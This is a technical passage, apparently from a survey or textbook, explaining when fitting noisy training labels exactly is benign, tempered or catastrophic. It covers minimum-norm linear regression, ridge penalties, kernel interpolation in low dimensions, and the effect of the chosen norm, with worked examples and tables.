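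If each eigenvalue is half the previous one, the total variance in the directions after the first k is twice the (k+1)th eigenvalue. The first effective rank is therefore 2 for every k and never reaches b·n. More data only raise b·n, so the excess risk stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance.

Adding a little variance in many directions fixes the problem, as the last row shows. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version for eigenvalues that fall exponentially, with the same small amount added to the eigenvalue in each of p directions. In this setting, overfitting is benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

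The conditions for benign overfitting are much narrower if the covariance matrix is fixed and has infinitely many directions. If its eigenvalues are proportional to k^(−α)·(ln(k + 1))^(−β), where β is here an exponent, overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. A slower decay makes the total variance infinite, while a decay like 1/k² leaves too few directions to spread the noise across. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is typical in spaces with a very large but finite number of dimensions and unusual in infinite-dimensional ones.

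### How weak directions absorb the noise

The second row of the table also shows the mechanism. The interpolator's weights are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and XXᵀ is the sum of a part from the five strong directions and a part from the 10,000 weak ones. Each diagonal entry of the weak part is the squared length of one input's tail, which is close to 10. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two unrelated tails, typically about 0.1 in size. All eigenvalues of the weak part lie between about 8 and 12, so this part is close to 10 times the identity matrix.

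If Xₛ contains only the strong coordinates, the weights on those coordinates are therefore approximately

Xₛᵀ(XₛXₛᵀ + 10·I)⁻¹y,

which is the formula for ridge regression with a penalty of 10. This penalty applies to the sum of the squared errors. Written as λ, the penalty on the average squared error, it is 10/100 = 0.1. Nobody imposed it, and the complete predictor still fits every label exactly. In the strong directions, however, the predictor behaves as if it had a penalty, which multiplies each weight by roughly 100/110.

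Ridge regression leaves a residual at every training point, and the minimum-norm interpolator uses the weak directions to fit it. Suppose the residual at one point is e. Adding e/10 times that point's tail to the weights changes the prediction there by e, because the tail has squared length 10. The same change shifts the prediction at a new input by only about 0.01e, because the two tails are almost perpendicular. Fitting a hundred residuals of typical size σ, with random signs, shifts a new prediction by about 0.1σ. The resulting squared error is about 0.01σ², which is the n/R* term in the theorem.

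When each eigenvalue is half the previous one, the next direction always holds half of the remaining variance, so any two tails overlap strongly. Noise stored for one point then affects predictions for others. Exact fitting does not by itself cause this problem. The floor σ²n/(p − n − 1) goes to zero as the number of directions grows, so some exact fits have a tiny excess risk. These fits put the noise in extremely weak directions, which requires a huge Euclidean norm, and finding them requires good prior knowledge of both the true weights and the covariance.

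The survey *Deep learning* describes a benign interpolator as the sum of a simple component that predicts and a spiky component that fits the noise. It calls the effect of the weak directions "self-induced regularization", as distinct from the implicit regularisation of gradient descent. Gradient descent selects the minimum-norm solution, but the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix determine whether that solution behaves as if it had a useful ridge penalty. The idea that noise in the inputs acts like a penalty predates the interest in interpolation, and Hastie and colleagues trace it to papers by Webb in 1994 and Bishop in 1995.

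### Minimum norm against a tuned ridge penalty

A ridge penalty chosen for the lowest test error can't do worse than the minimum-norm interpolator, which is its limit at zero. The practical question is how much the tuning gains. With equal variances, Hastie and colleagues find that the best penalty on the summed squared errors is

pσ²/‖β‖²,

which is never zero when there is noise. For ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, it reduces the excess risk from 10.45 to 1.98 at 1.1 features per point, from 3.50 to 3.11 at 2, and from 4.61 to 4.59 at 10. Tuning matters enormously near the interpolation threshold and hardly at all far beyond it. In the example with missing features, a tuned penalty reaches about 4.2 with one to two features per point, compared with 4.62 for the best interpolator. The same authors show that a positive penalty is best whenever the true weights have no special relation to the directions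 in which the inputs vary most.

The result changes if the signal lies mainly in the strong directions. Tsigler and Bartlett prove bounds in which an explicit penalty P, again on the summed squared errors, appears only in the sum P + T, where T is the total variance of the tail. In the example with five strong directions, T is 10. If the true weights lie entirely in those directions, the bounds on the missed signal and on the noise are, with all constants set to 1,

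‖β‖²·((P + 10)/100)² and σ²·(0.05 + 1/(P + 10)²).

Increasing the penalty loses more signal but lets in less noise. The table shows the sum of the two bounds for three signal strengths, in multiples of σ². The numbers are only indicative because the constants are missing.

| Explicit penalty P | ‖β‖² = 0.1σ² | ‖β‖² = σ² | ‖β‖² = 100σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.34 |
| 0 (minimum norm) | 0.061 | 0.070 | 1.06 |
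| 10 | 0.057 | 0.093 | 4.05 |

With a weak signal, a positive penalty is slightly better. When signal and noise are equal in size, the built-in penalty of 10 is right, so the best explicit penalty is zero. With a strong signal, 10 is too much, and a negative explicit penalty helps by cancelling part of it. But the smallest eigenvalue of the weak part is about 8, so the weights can become arbitrarily large as the explicit penalty P approaches −8.

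A negative penalty does not give an exact fit either. In the running example with input (3, 4) and label 10, a penalty of −5 gives the weights 10/(25 − 5)·(3, 4) = (1.5, 2), which predict 12.5. With more features than data points, the ridge objective has no minimum for a negative penalty, because increasing the weights in the null space of X lowers it without limit. The formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + P·I)⁻¹y is still meaningful.

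*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that when a growing number of pure-noise features adds a fixed built-in penalty, the best explicit penalty in the limit is the usual best penalty minus the built-in one. With five real features of variance 1 and a built-in penalty of 10, the best explicit penalty is 5σ²/‖β‖² − 10, which is negative when ‖β‖² is above σ²/2. The changeover point in the table above is higher because 10,000 weak features are too few to stop the stored noise from adding to the prediction error.

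Hastie and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which a few hidden variables determine the label and each visible feature is a noisy measurement of them. With d hidden variables and many more features, minimum-norm regression on the features approximates ridge regression on the hidden variables with a penalty of d. In one of their settings, the label noise has variance 0.01 and the signal has size 1, so the best penalty for a regression on the hidden variables would be 0.01d. The built-in penalty of d is a hundred times larger, which explains why they find the lowest risk as the explicit penalty goes to zero. In this model, adding features keeps improving the predictions because it averages out the measurement noise.

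The effect also occurs outside such models. According to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), Kobak and colleagues observed in 2020 that a negative penalty can be best on real data. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) explains the effect by deriving the exact risk, and reports that a zero or negative penalty can also help in certain two-layer neural networks.

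Negative penalties can help for a different reason when there are fewer features than data points. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, consider small datasets in which the signal lies in the low-variance directions of the features. Ordinary ridge regression shrinks those directions most, and a negative adjustment to a penalty that is already too large restores them. This result is not evidence for interpolation, because the model in their setting usually cannot fit the labels exactly.

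In practice nobody knows the signal strength or the eigenvalues in advance. Hastie and colleagues prove, for equal variances, that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same risk in the limit as the best penalty. This method predicts each training label from all the others. They also give a shortcut for the minimum-norm interpolator, whose training error of zero is uninformative. The leave-one-out error is the average over training points of

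([(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)².

In the running example this is (0.4/0.04)² = 100, the squared error of predicting zero for the label 10 when no other data are available. The formula requires only one matrix inverse and also works for kernels, so checking whether an exact fit is harmless on a given dataset takes little more computation than the fit itself.

### When the linear model is wrong

All these results assume that the average label is a linear function of the input. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2023) shows that without this assumption the excess risk generally does not go to zero, even if the covariance matrix is ideal for benign overfitting. In this analysis, each input has a fixed number of ordinary coordinates and a high-dimensional tail, and the tails of different inputs are nearly perpendicular.

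The reason follows from the way the tails store residuals. Storing a residual e in a tail t adds e²/‖t‖² to the squared norm, so points with long tails are cheap to fit and points with short tails are expensive. The minimum-norm rule therefore chooses the weights w on the ordinary coordinates xᵢ to minimise

‖w‖² + Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)²/‖tᵢ‖².

As the amount of data grows, this becomes least squares that weights each point differently. Weighted and unweighted least squares both converge to the true coefficients if the linear model is right, but they can converge to different answers if it is wrong.

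In Shamir's example, one ordinary coordinate x is uniform on an interval around zero, the label is exp(x), and the squared length of the tail is close to the label. For the interval from −1 to 1, the best linear predictor without a constant term has a weight of about 1.10 on x. The interpolator gives less importance to points with large labels, which exactly removes the trend. As the amount of data and the number of weak directions grow, its weight on x converges to zero and its excess risk converges to about 0.41, out of a total error of 1.81.

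The failure depends on tail lengths varying with the input or the label. If all tails have about the same length, weighted and unweighted least squares agree, and the interpolator converges to the best linear predictor. This happens when the weak coordinates are numerous, independent and equally variable. Shamir argues that linear models are rarely correct in practice, but the theorem does not establish how much tail lengths distort the fit on real data. His proof also requires the number of dimensions to grow faster than the cube of the number of data points, which is a stronger condition than in the earlier theory.

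The same paper shows that interpolation cannot be benign for every measure of error. Training with squared error, absolute error or many other losses leads to the same minimum-norm interpolator, but the best predictor depends on the loss. Suppose the labels are 1 in 90% of cases and 11 in the other 10%, whatever the input, and the model includes a constant feature. The interpolator's predictions for new inputs then converge to the mean, 2. This is the best prediction for squared error, but the best for absolute error is the median, 1. Predicting 2 gives an average absolute error of 1.8, compared with 1 for the median.

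### Why classification is easier

A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, 2020) prove that, depending on the covariance of the inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator may do well at both classification and regression, badly at both, or well only at classification. Their analysis uses survival, which is the fraction of the true weight that remains after the built-in shrinkage, and contamination, which is the random error that the irrelevant features add to a prediction. Regression needs survival close to 1 and contamination close to 0, whereas classification only needs survival to be much larger than contamination.

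Suppose there are 100 training points, one informative feature of variance 1, and 100 million irrelevant features of variance 0.0001 each. The irrelevant features have a total variance of 10,000, which acts as a ridge penalty of that size. If the label equals the informative feature, the learned weight is about 100/10,100, or 0.01 instead of 1, and the excess risk is 98% of that from always predicting zero. If the label is only the sign of the informative feature, the learned weight is about 0.008, and the irrelevant features add an error of about 0.001 to a typical prediction. The predicted sign is then wrong for only about 4% of new inputs, although the outputs are useless as numerical estimates.

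Muthukumar and colleagues also connect the interpolator to the support vector machine, a standard classifier. The hard-margin version chooses the smallest weights that give every training point an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The points with an output of exactly 1 are the support vectors. If the inputs have enough weak directions, every training point becomes a support vector, so every output equals its label of 1 or −1 and the machine is the same as the minimum-norm interpolator. They first noticed this in an experiment with 32 training points, 16,384 Fourier features and 10% label noise. When the feature variances fell as 1/k^m, all points were support vectors for m below 2. When every point is a support vector, gradient descent on squared error and on the usual classification losses leads to the same classifier.

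Shamir's analysis covers support vector machines that do not interpolate the labels. If the ordinary coordinates already give a point an output above 1, its tail need not contribute anything. Otherwise, the tail makes up the shortfall. In the limit, the weights on the ordinary coordinates therefore minimise the average squared shortfall, again divided by the squared length of the tail. Predictors with a small shortfall tend to have the right sign, so minimising it is reasonable even if the labels follow no linear formula. If a linear rule separates the two classes with a margin and a small enough fraction of the labels is flipped at random, overfitting is benign under mild conditions. For certain symmetric distributions, any fraction below one half is small enough. Shamir also gives a counterexample showing that overfitting is not always benign in classification.

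A ridge penalty also helps less here. In the classification model from *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (Tsigler et al., 2025), if no labels are flipped, a larger penalty never helps and can do harm.

Regression and classification can also respond differently to the same change in the inputs. In *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, Liu and Xia (2026) compare giving a model two groups of features, such as data from two sensors, together and one at a time. For regression, they identify a condition on the effective ranks that guarantees the covariance requirements for benign overfitting. If each group satisfies this condition, so does the combination, however the groups depend on each other. If the groups don't both satisfy it, they can produce a lasting error together even when each is harmless alone. Classification has no such guarantee,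 because combining the groups can weaken the surviving signal while reducing contamination, or do the reverse. In one of their constructions, overfitting is harmful for both tasks with either group alone, but combining the groups makes it benign for classification while it remains harmful for regression.

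## Kernel methods in few dimensions: when fitting the noise does lasting harm

In linear regression, memorised noise is harmless if the inputs vary weakly in far more directions than there are training points. A kernel on a line or a plane has infinitely many features, but they are all functions of the same one or two coordinates. As the training set grows, the inputs get closer together, and the minimum-norm interpolator becomes less able to fit the noise without affecting its predictions at new inputs.

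### Noise on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, and let the squared norm of a function be the integral of its squared slope. The exact fit with the smallest norm joins neighbouring training points with straight segments, because a constant slope minimises the integral between each pair of points.

At a fraction t of the way across a gap, the prediction is (1 − t)·y₁ + t·y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the labels at the two ends. If the labels have independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the prediction has variance

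((1 − t)² + t²)·σ².

This is σ² at the training points and σ²/2 in the middle of the gap. Its average over the gap is (1/3 + 1/3)σ² = 2σ²/3.

The result does not depend on the width of the gap. More data make the gaps narrower, which removes the error from missed signal if the target is smooth, but the noise still contributes an error of 2σ²/3. Averaging the labels of the 100 nearest points instead would reduce that contribution to σ²/100. With n evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, the slope of the fit has a noise variance of 2σ²n², so it gets noisier as data accumulate.

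Some exact fits with larger norms have much lower error. One is the target function plus a narrow triangular spike at each training point, just high enough to reach the noisy label. If each spike extends a distance w to either side, the spikes add 2σ²n/w to the expected squared norm and 2σ²nw/3 to the error. Spikes that just reach the neighbouring points, with w = 1/n, give the same error from noise as straight segments, 0.67σ². Spikes a tenth as wide cut this error to 0.07σ² and make the noise part of the norm about 3.2 times larger. The minimum-norm rule excludes this better fit because narrow spikes are steep, which increases the norm.

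This calculation also applies to the Laplacian kernel on a line. Its minimum-norm interpolator approaches the piecewise linear fit as the training points get closer together.

### Inconsistency in any fixed dimension

A method is consistent if its excess risk goes to zero as the sample size n grows. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that the Laplacian-kernel interpolator is inconsistent in every fixed odd dimension d. They assume that the inputs are drawn independently from a density on the unit ball that is bounded above and away from zero. The target is smooth and not identically zero, and each label is the target's value plus or minus 1 with equal probability. With probability close to 1, the excess risk is at least a positive constant that does not depend on n. The result holds for every kernel width,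 including one chosen after seeing the data.

The proof considers separately kernels that are wide and narrow compared with the typical distance between neighbouring inputs, which is about n^(−1/d). A wide kernel makes the interpolator smooth on that scale. Since the interpolator is off by exactly 1 at every training point, it must also be wrong in a neighbourhood around most of them. Each neighbourhood has a volume of about 1/n, so together they cover a fixed share of the ball. A narrow kernel confines the damage from noise, but its predictions fall towards zero between the training points and miss the target, so no width avoids both failures. The proof requires that the target not be zero everywhere because otherwise a prediction of zero between the points would be right.

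Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, removes the restriction to odd dimensions and extends the result to other kernels. A Sobolev space of order s contains functions whose derivatives up to order s are square-integrable, and its norm adds up the sizes of those derivatives. Buchholz assumes normally distributed noise and similar conditions on the inputs and the target, and proves inconsistency for any s between d/2 and 3d/4. The Laplacian kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, so it falls in this range when d is greater than 2.

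The proof does not extend to very smooth kernels such as the Gaussian. For smoothness above d, the norm of the interpolator depends on the closest pair of inputs instead of the typical spacing. Among 10,000 random points in a unit square, neighbours are typically about 0.01 apart, but the closest pair is about 0.0001 apart. Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels are inconsistent too. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022), cover the Gaussian kernel by assuming evenly spaced inputs, which simplifies the analysis. They show that the interpolator does not converge to any non-zero target, whatever the kernel width, even if the width is adapted to the data.

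These theorems concern exact minimum-norm fits, which training only approximates. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for Sobolev kernels in Buchholz's range, a function still has a lasting excess risk if its training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum norm. Gradient descent from zero always meets the norm condition, with or without a ridge penalty, so stopping a little before an exact fit does not remove the excess risk.

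Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, allow norms that do not come from a kernel, noise whose size varies with the input, and most common measures of error. They consider every exact fit with a norm of at most γ times the minimum. If the norm measures derivatives up to order k by their average p-th power, and k is between d/p and 1.5d/p, the excess risk of all these fits is at least

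C·γ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C does not depend on n. In three dimensions with k = 2 and p = 2, the exponent is −6, so doubling the permitted norm lowers this floor by a factor of 64. For the problem on a line, where k = 1, the formula gives γ^(−2). That case is outside the theorem's range, but the spike calculation gives the same answer: ten times the squared norm, a tenth of the error.

Tuned ridge regression does converge in these problems. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, takes this as evidence that the penalty must be tuned to get the best rates. Yang also measures error in norms that include errors in slope as well as in value. For Sobolev kernels, the interpolator's error in any such norm grows with the amount of data, as the slope does in the example on the line.

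### How extra dimensions dilute the noise

The piecewise linear fit extends to d dimensions if we divide the region between the training inputs into simplices (triangles in a plane, tetrahedra in space) and interpolate linearly within each. Each prediction is then a weighted average of d + 1 labels instead of two. This method is easy to analyse, though it is not generally the minimum-norm interpolator of any standard kernel. The sum of the squared weights, averaged over a simplex, is 2/(d + 2).

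The table gives this number and the share of new inputs that get the wrong sign when the correct label is 1 everywhere nearby and noise has changed 10% of the training labels to −1.

| Dimension d | Noise error, as a multiple of σ² | Wrong signs with 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.02 | under 0.001% |

In every row, more data do not reduce the harm. It would be hard to detect in 100 dimensions, particularly in a classifier.

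*Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) proves an upper bound on the error of kernel interpolators when the number of dimensions, d, grows in proportion to the number of training points. The bound requires the inputs to be a linear transformation of independent coordinates and the target to have a finite norm. The kernel is a smooth, curved function of the inner product divided by d, such as exp(2⟨x, z⟩/d).

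In high dimensions, the kernel's curvature acts as a ridge penalty. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1. For two different inputs, ⟨x, z⟩/d is close to zero, so the kernel value is close to the linear approximation 1 + 2⟨x, z⟩/d. For an input paired with itself, ⟨x, x⟩/d is close to 1, and the kernel value is about e² = 7.39, whereas the linear approximation gives 3. The kernel matrix is therefore close to a linear kernel matrix plus 4.39 times the identity, which has the same effect as adding a ridge penalty of 4.39 to the summed squared errors. This fails in low dimensions because neighbouring inputs have kernel values almost as large as those on the diagonal.

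The built-in penalty can be too small or too large. Liang and Rakhlin calculate their bounds for 500 training points in 100 dimensions, changing how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions. When a few directions dominate, the bound on the noise term is 14.3 and the bound on missed signal is 0.08. When the variance is spread most evenly, the noise bound falls to 0.19 and the missed-signal bound rises to 1.62. High dimension therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions, and the best results come from an intermediate spread.

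They also tested kernel ridge regression on pairs of MNIST digits, with the penalty set to zero and to eight positive values from 0.01 to 1.28. For virtually every pair, test error fell steadily as the penalty decreased and was lowest at zero. This supports exact fitting more strongly than a small gap between early stopping and an exact fit does, but the labels contained almost no noise, and a positive penalty below 0.01 might have done better than zero.

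The dimension d need not grow as fast as the number of training points n. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending to Product Kernels*, study kernels that are products of one factor per coordinate, including the Gaussian, when n is proportional to a power of d. The eigenvalues of such kernels fall into groups, with about d of size 1/d, about d² of size 1/d², and so on. Their theorems concern ridge regression with a tuned penalty. The error of this method has plateaus and several descents as n grows.

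The same steps suggest when interpolation is benign. The noise formula from linear regression, which compares the number of strong directions and the effective rank of the weak ones with n, is only a rough guide here because kernel features depend on each other. For d = 100 and n = 1,000, about 100 directions are strong and 10,000 are weak, so fitting the noise adds about (100/1,000 + 1,000/10,000)σ² = 0.2σ² to the error. At n = 10,000 the weak directions of that size no longer outnumber the data points, so they no longer limit the harm from fitting the noise. At n = 100,000 the next step supplies about a million weak directions, and the estimate returns to 0.2σ². If n grows like d^1.5, both terms shrink like 1/√d and overfitting is benign. This does not contradict the inconsistency theorems, which hold d fixed.

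### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An inconsistent predictor can have an excess risk of 1% of the noise variance or an infinite one. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) therefore divide harmful overfitting into two kinds. Overfitting is tempered if the excess risk settles at a positive constant as n grows, as it does for the piecewise linear fit. It is catastrophic if the excess risk grows without bound or, in classification, if the classifier ends up no better than guessing.

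For kernels, the theory predicts the outcome from the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the kernel favours each of a sequence of basic functions. At a given n, the interpolator learns a fraction Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the i-th function, where κ takes whatever value makes the fractions add up to n. When the missed signal is negligible, the test error is

σ²·n/(n − ΣLᵢ²).

The error is close to σ² when the learning is spread thinly over very many functions, because the squares then sum to almost zero. If the kernel instead learns about n functions almost completely and the rest hardly at all, the squares sum to nearly n and the error becomes very large. For eigenvalues proportional to i^(−α), the sum of squares is (1 − 1/α)·n and the error is exactly ασ².

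| Decay of the eigenvalues | Kernel | Predicted limit of the test error |
|---|---|---|
| Barely slower than every power i^(−α) with α above 1 | No well-known kernel in fixed dimension | σ² (benign) |
| Like i^(−α), with α above 1 | Laplacian, with α = 1 + 1/d | ασ² (tempered) |
| Much faster than any power | Gaussian | Infinite (catastrophic) |

The Laplacian kernel's excess risk should therefore be σ²/d. Mallinar and colleagues measured it in several dimensions and found that it shrank roughly as 1/d. A related experiment used inputs from a sphere and labels that were pure noise. As the amount of training data increased, error levelled off with the Laplacian kernel and grew with the Gaussian kernel. With a small ridge penalty, the Gaussian kernel learned to predict zero. Without the penalty, its error took more data to start growing in higher dimensions.

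The theory treats the basic functions as independent normal variables, so it is not a proof. On a line, it predicts an excess risk of σ² for the Laplacian kernel, but the true value is 2σ²/3. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this simplification is safe with a strong ridge penalty but can fail badly without one. In the paper's experiments on a disk, the noise error stayed constant for the Laplacian kernel, as predicted, but kept growing for a kernel that describes very wide networks with one hidden layer. The eigenvalues alone predict tempered overfitting for the second kernel, so their decay rate is not enough to determine the type of overfitting.

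Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks to fit noisy labels exactly. They flipped some of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a large image-recognition network to tell animals from vehicles. Its error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels and approached a positive limit as the training set grew. In classification tasks this limit was close to the share of flipped labels, as on the line in the table above. On SVHN images of the digits 0 and 1, networks approached zero test error despite the noise when training was stopped early, but not when they were fully trained.

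A smaller network had to learn the constant 1 from labels with noise of variance 1. Its test error was nearly optimal early in training. Once its training error fell below the noise variance, it could reduce that error further only by fitting noise, and its test error rose from then on. These networks show that many exact fits in practice are tempered. The experiments do not isolate the effect of a small norm, because they did not compare exact fits of different norms.

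### Norms that allow narrow spikes

The inconsistency theorems hold for standard norms, under which narrow spikes are expensive. Haas and colleagues changed the norm. Their "spiky-smooth" kernel is the sum of an ordinary kernel and ρ times a very narrow one. Because the narrow kernel is almost zero between different training inputs, it only adds ρ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. The interpolator's coefficients are then

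α = (K + ρI)⁻¹y,

where K is the matrix of the ordinary kernel. Like the weak directions in linear regression, the narrow kernel acts as a ridge penalty, here ρ, on the smooth part of the fit. It stores what the smooth part misses in a spike of height ραᵢ at each training point.

Suppose two neighbouring inputs have labels 12 and 8, the true value is 10 everywhere, and the Gaussian kernel between the inputs is 0.99. The plain minimum-norm interpolator falls steeply from 12 to 8 and keeps falling, so one step beyond the second input it predicts 3.9. With ρ = 0.1, the smooth part equals 9.7 and 9.3 at the two inputs, and spikes of 2.3 and −1.3 make the fit exact. The prediction one step beyond the second input is then 8.8.

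If the spikes become narrow enough as data accumulate and ρ follows a suitable schedule, this interpolator converges to the target at the best possible rate in any fixed dimension. Haas and colleagues conclude that the harm from fitting noise depends on whether the fit has large enough derivatives, not on the dimension itself. They obtain a similar effect in wide networks by adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. In a two-dimensional test, such a network fitted noisy data and still predicted well. When they removed the sine wave after training, the smooth part remained.

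The construction is a minimum-norm interpolator, so exact fitting is not inherently harmful in low dimensions. But ρ acts as a ridge penalty, and choosing it requires the same knowledge of the noise. Away from the training inputs, the predictions are nearly the same as those of ridge regression, so fitting the data exactly does not improve accuracy.

Varying the kernel width from point to point can also make interpolation more flexible. He, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Analysis of Kernel Ridgeless Regression with Asymmetric Kernel Learning*, give each kernel function its own width. They place kernel functions at only a small subset of the training points and learn the widths from the remaining data. The method fitted a noisy one-dimensional signal well where an ordinary Gaussian interpolator failed. This result is weak evidence about minimum-norm interpolation, however, because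 limiting the number of kernel functions is itself a form of regularisation, equivalent to penalising that number.

Some rules also fit the data exactly without using a norm. Mallinar and colleagues list one that predicts a weighted average of all training labels, where a label's weight grows without limit as the new input approaches its training point. With a suitable choice of weights, this rule reproduces every label and is consistent even in one dimension. Its predictions form a smooth curve with sharp spikes, like Haas and colleagues' fit.

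### Noise, dimension and sample size in the MNIST results

The kernel interpolators of 2018 did well on MNIST, even with wrong labels, although they have been proved inconsistent. They did well partly because the original labels had almost no noise. A tempered method's excess risk is proportional to the noise, so on clean data it is nearly as good as a benign one.

The runs with 10% random labels are more informative. If memorising those labels did no harm, the expected error would be 9% plus 0.9 times the error on clean data. The table shows by how many percentage points the measured errors exceeded this.

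| Exact fit | 500 images | 15,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Laplacian kernel | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 6.8 | 8.1 |

The harm from fitting the noise stayed large for nearest neighbour, as expected for a tempered method that copies a single training label. It shrank with more data for both kernels, but two sample sizes are too few to show whether it would have levelled off. Classification error also understates the harm, because it depends only on which of the ten outputs is largest.

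The harm also shrinks as the dimension grows. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the predicted excess risk of the Laplacian kernel is about 0.13% of the noise variance. That figure is too low, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and the eigenvalues depend on the number of ways in which images actually vary. If images varied in only ten ways, the prediction would be 10%, which is still much better than on a line. The inconsistency theorems allow such small values because they prove that a positive lower bound exists without giving its size. Haas and colleagues note that their method does not show how this bound depends on the dimension.

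Sample size matters most for the Gaussian kernel, whose predicted failure is catastrophic but may begin only at sample sizes that no experiment reaches. All the real datasets in the 2018 study had at least 100 input dimensions and at most 60,000 training examples. The study did not test large, noisy datasets with two or three input variables, such as measurements over time or across a map. For those datasets, the theorems predict that an exact fit with a standard kernel will stay worse than a fit with a tuned ridge penalty, no matter how much data is added.

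## How the choice of norm changes the result

Most of the results so far concern predictors that minimise either the Euclidean norm of the weights or the norm defined by a particular kernel. The exact fit with the smallest norm depends on which norm is chosen and on the units of the inputs.

### Units and coordinates

In the running example, the input is (3, 4), the label is 10 and the minimum-norm weights are (1.2, 1.6). Suppose the second coordinate is a length in centimetres, and we record it in millimetres instead. The input becomes (3, 40), and the minimum-norm weights become (10/1,609)·(3, 40), or about (0.019, 0.2486). A weight of 0.2486 per millimetre is 2.486 per centimetre, so in the original units the new weights are (0.019, 2.486). For the input (1, 0), the new fit predicts 0.019, while the first predicts 1.2. Both fits match the training label exactly, and the two datasets contain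 the same information.

In the original units, the second fit minimises w₁² + w₂²/100, so the smaller unit has cut the second weight's contribution to the squared norm by a factor of 100. If we instead stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 1.63, (2, 1) becomes the minimum-norm fit.

If we can also mix the coordinates, any exact fit can be the minimum-norm fit. In new coordinates Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, the minimum-norm fit to a single input x is a multiple of AᵀAx in the original coordinates. Every exact fit to a positive label points less than a right angle away from x, and a suitable A can make AᵀAx point in any such direction. With more training points, any exact fit can still be the minimum-norm fit, as long as the labels are not all zero.

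Scaling every coordinate to variance 1 is a common way to remove the dependence on units, but it is also a choice of norm, and it can be a bad one. In the earlier example with five strong directions and 10,000 weak ones, the weak directions absorbed the noise with little harm to predictions. After scaling, all 10,005 directions have the same variance, and with 100 training points the minimum-norm fit misses 99% of the signal.

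### Three norms and the targets they suit

The ℓ₁ norm of a weight vector is the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute weight. They belong to one family, the ℓp norms,

(|w₁|^p + |w₂|^p + …)^(1/p),

with ℓ∞ as the limit for large p. In the running example, the smallest ℓ₁ norm belongs to (0, 2.5), which served earlier as an example of a fit with a larger norm. The smallest ℓ∞ norm belongs to (1.43, 1.43).

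A slightly larger example shows which targets each norm suits. The inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and both labels are 2, so the exact fits are (2 − s, 2 − s, s) for any number s. The table gives the fit that each norm selects and that fit's squared distance from two targets that both produce these labels.

| Norm | Exact fit | Error if the target is (0, 0, 2) | Error if the target is (1, 1, 1) |
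|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| ℓ₂ | (0.67, 0.67, 1.33) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |

The ℓ₁ norm suits sparse targets, in which most weights are zero, and the ℓ∞ norm suits targets whose weights are all about the same size. The ℓ₂ norm is a compromise between the two and recovers neither target here.

Of the three norms, only ℓ₂ always gives the same fitted function when the inputs are rotated. If we rotate the running example so that (3, 4) lies along the first axis, the input becomes (5, 0), and the weights (2, 0) minimise both the ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ norms. In the original coordinates these weights are (1.2, 1.6), which matches the earlier ℓ₂ fit but not the earlier ℓ₁ fit of (0, 2.5). The ℓ∞ fit is no longer unique, since (2, w₂) has the same norm for every w₂ between −2 and 2. A preference for sparse weights therefore only makes sense if the individual coordinates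 are meaningful.

### A sparse target with noisy labels

If noise changes the second label from 2 to 2.3, the ℓ₁ fit becomes (0, 0.3, 2). All the noise goes into one weight, and the squared error is 0.09. The ℓ₂ fit moves by (−0.1, 0.2, 0.1), which has a squared length of 0.06. The gap is small in this example because there are three weights, but it becomes large when there are thousands.

With 100 training points and 5,000 independent features of variance 1, fitting the noise adds only about 2% of the noise variance σ² to the ℓ₂ interpolator's excess risk, because the interpolator spreads the noise over every weight. But it also misses 98% of the signal. The ℓ₁ interpolator can recover a sparse signal, but it has at most 100 nonzero weights over which to spread the noise. Its excess risk is roughly σ²/log(5,000/100), or about 26% of the noise variance.

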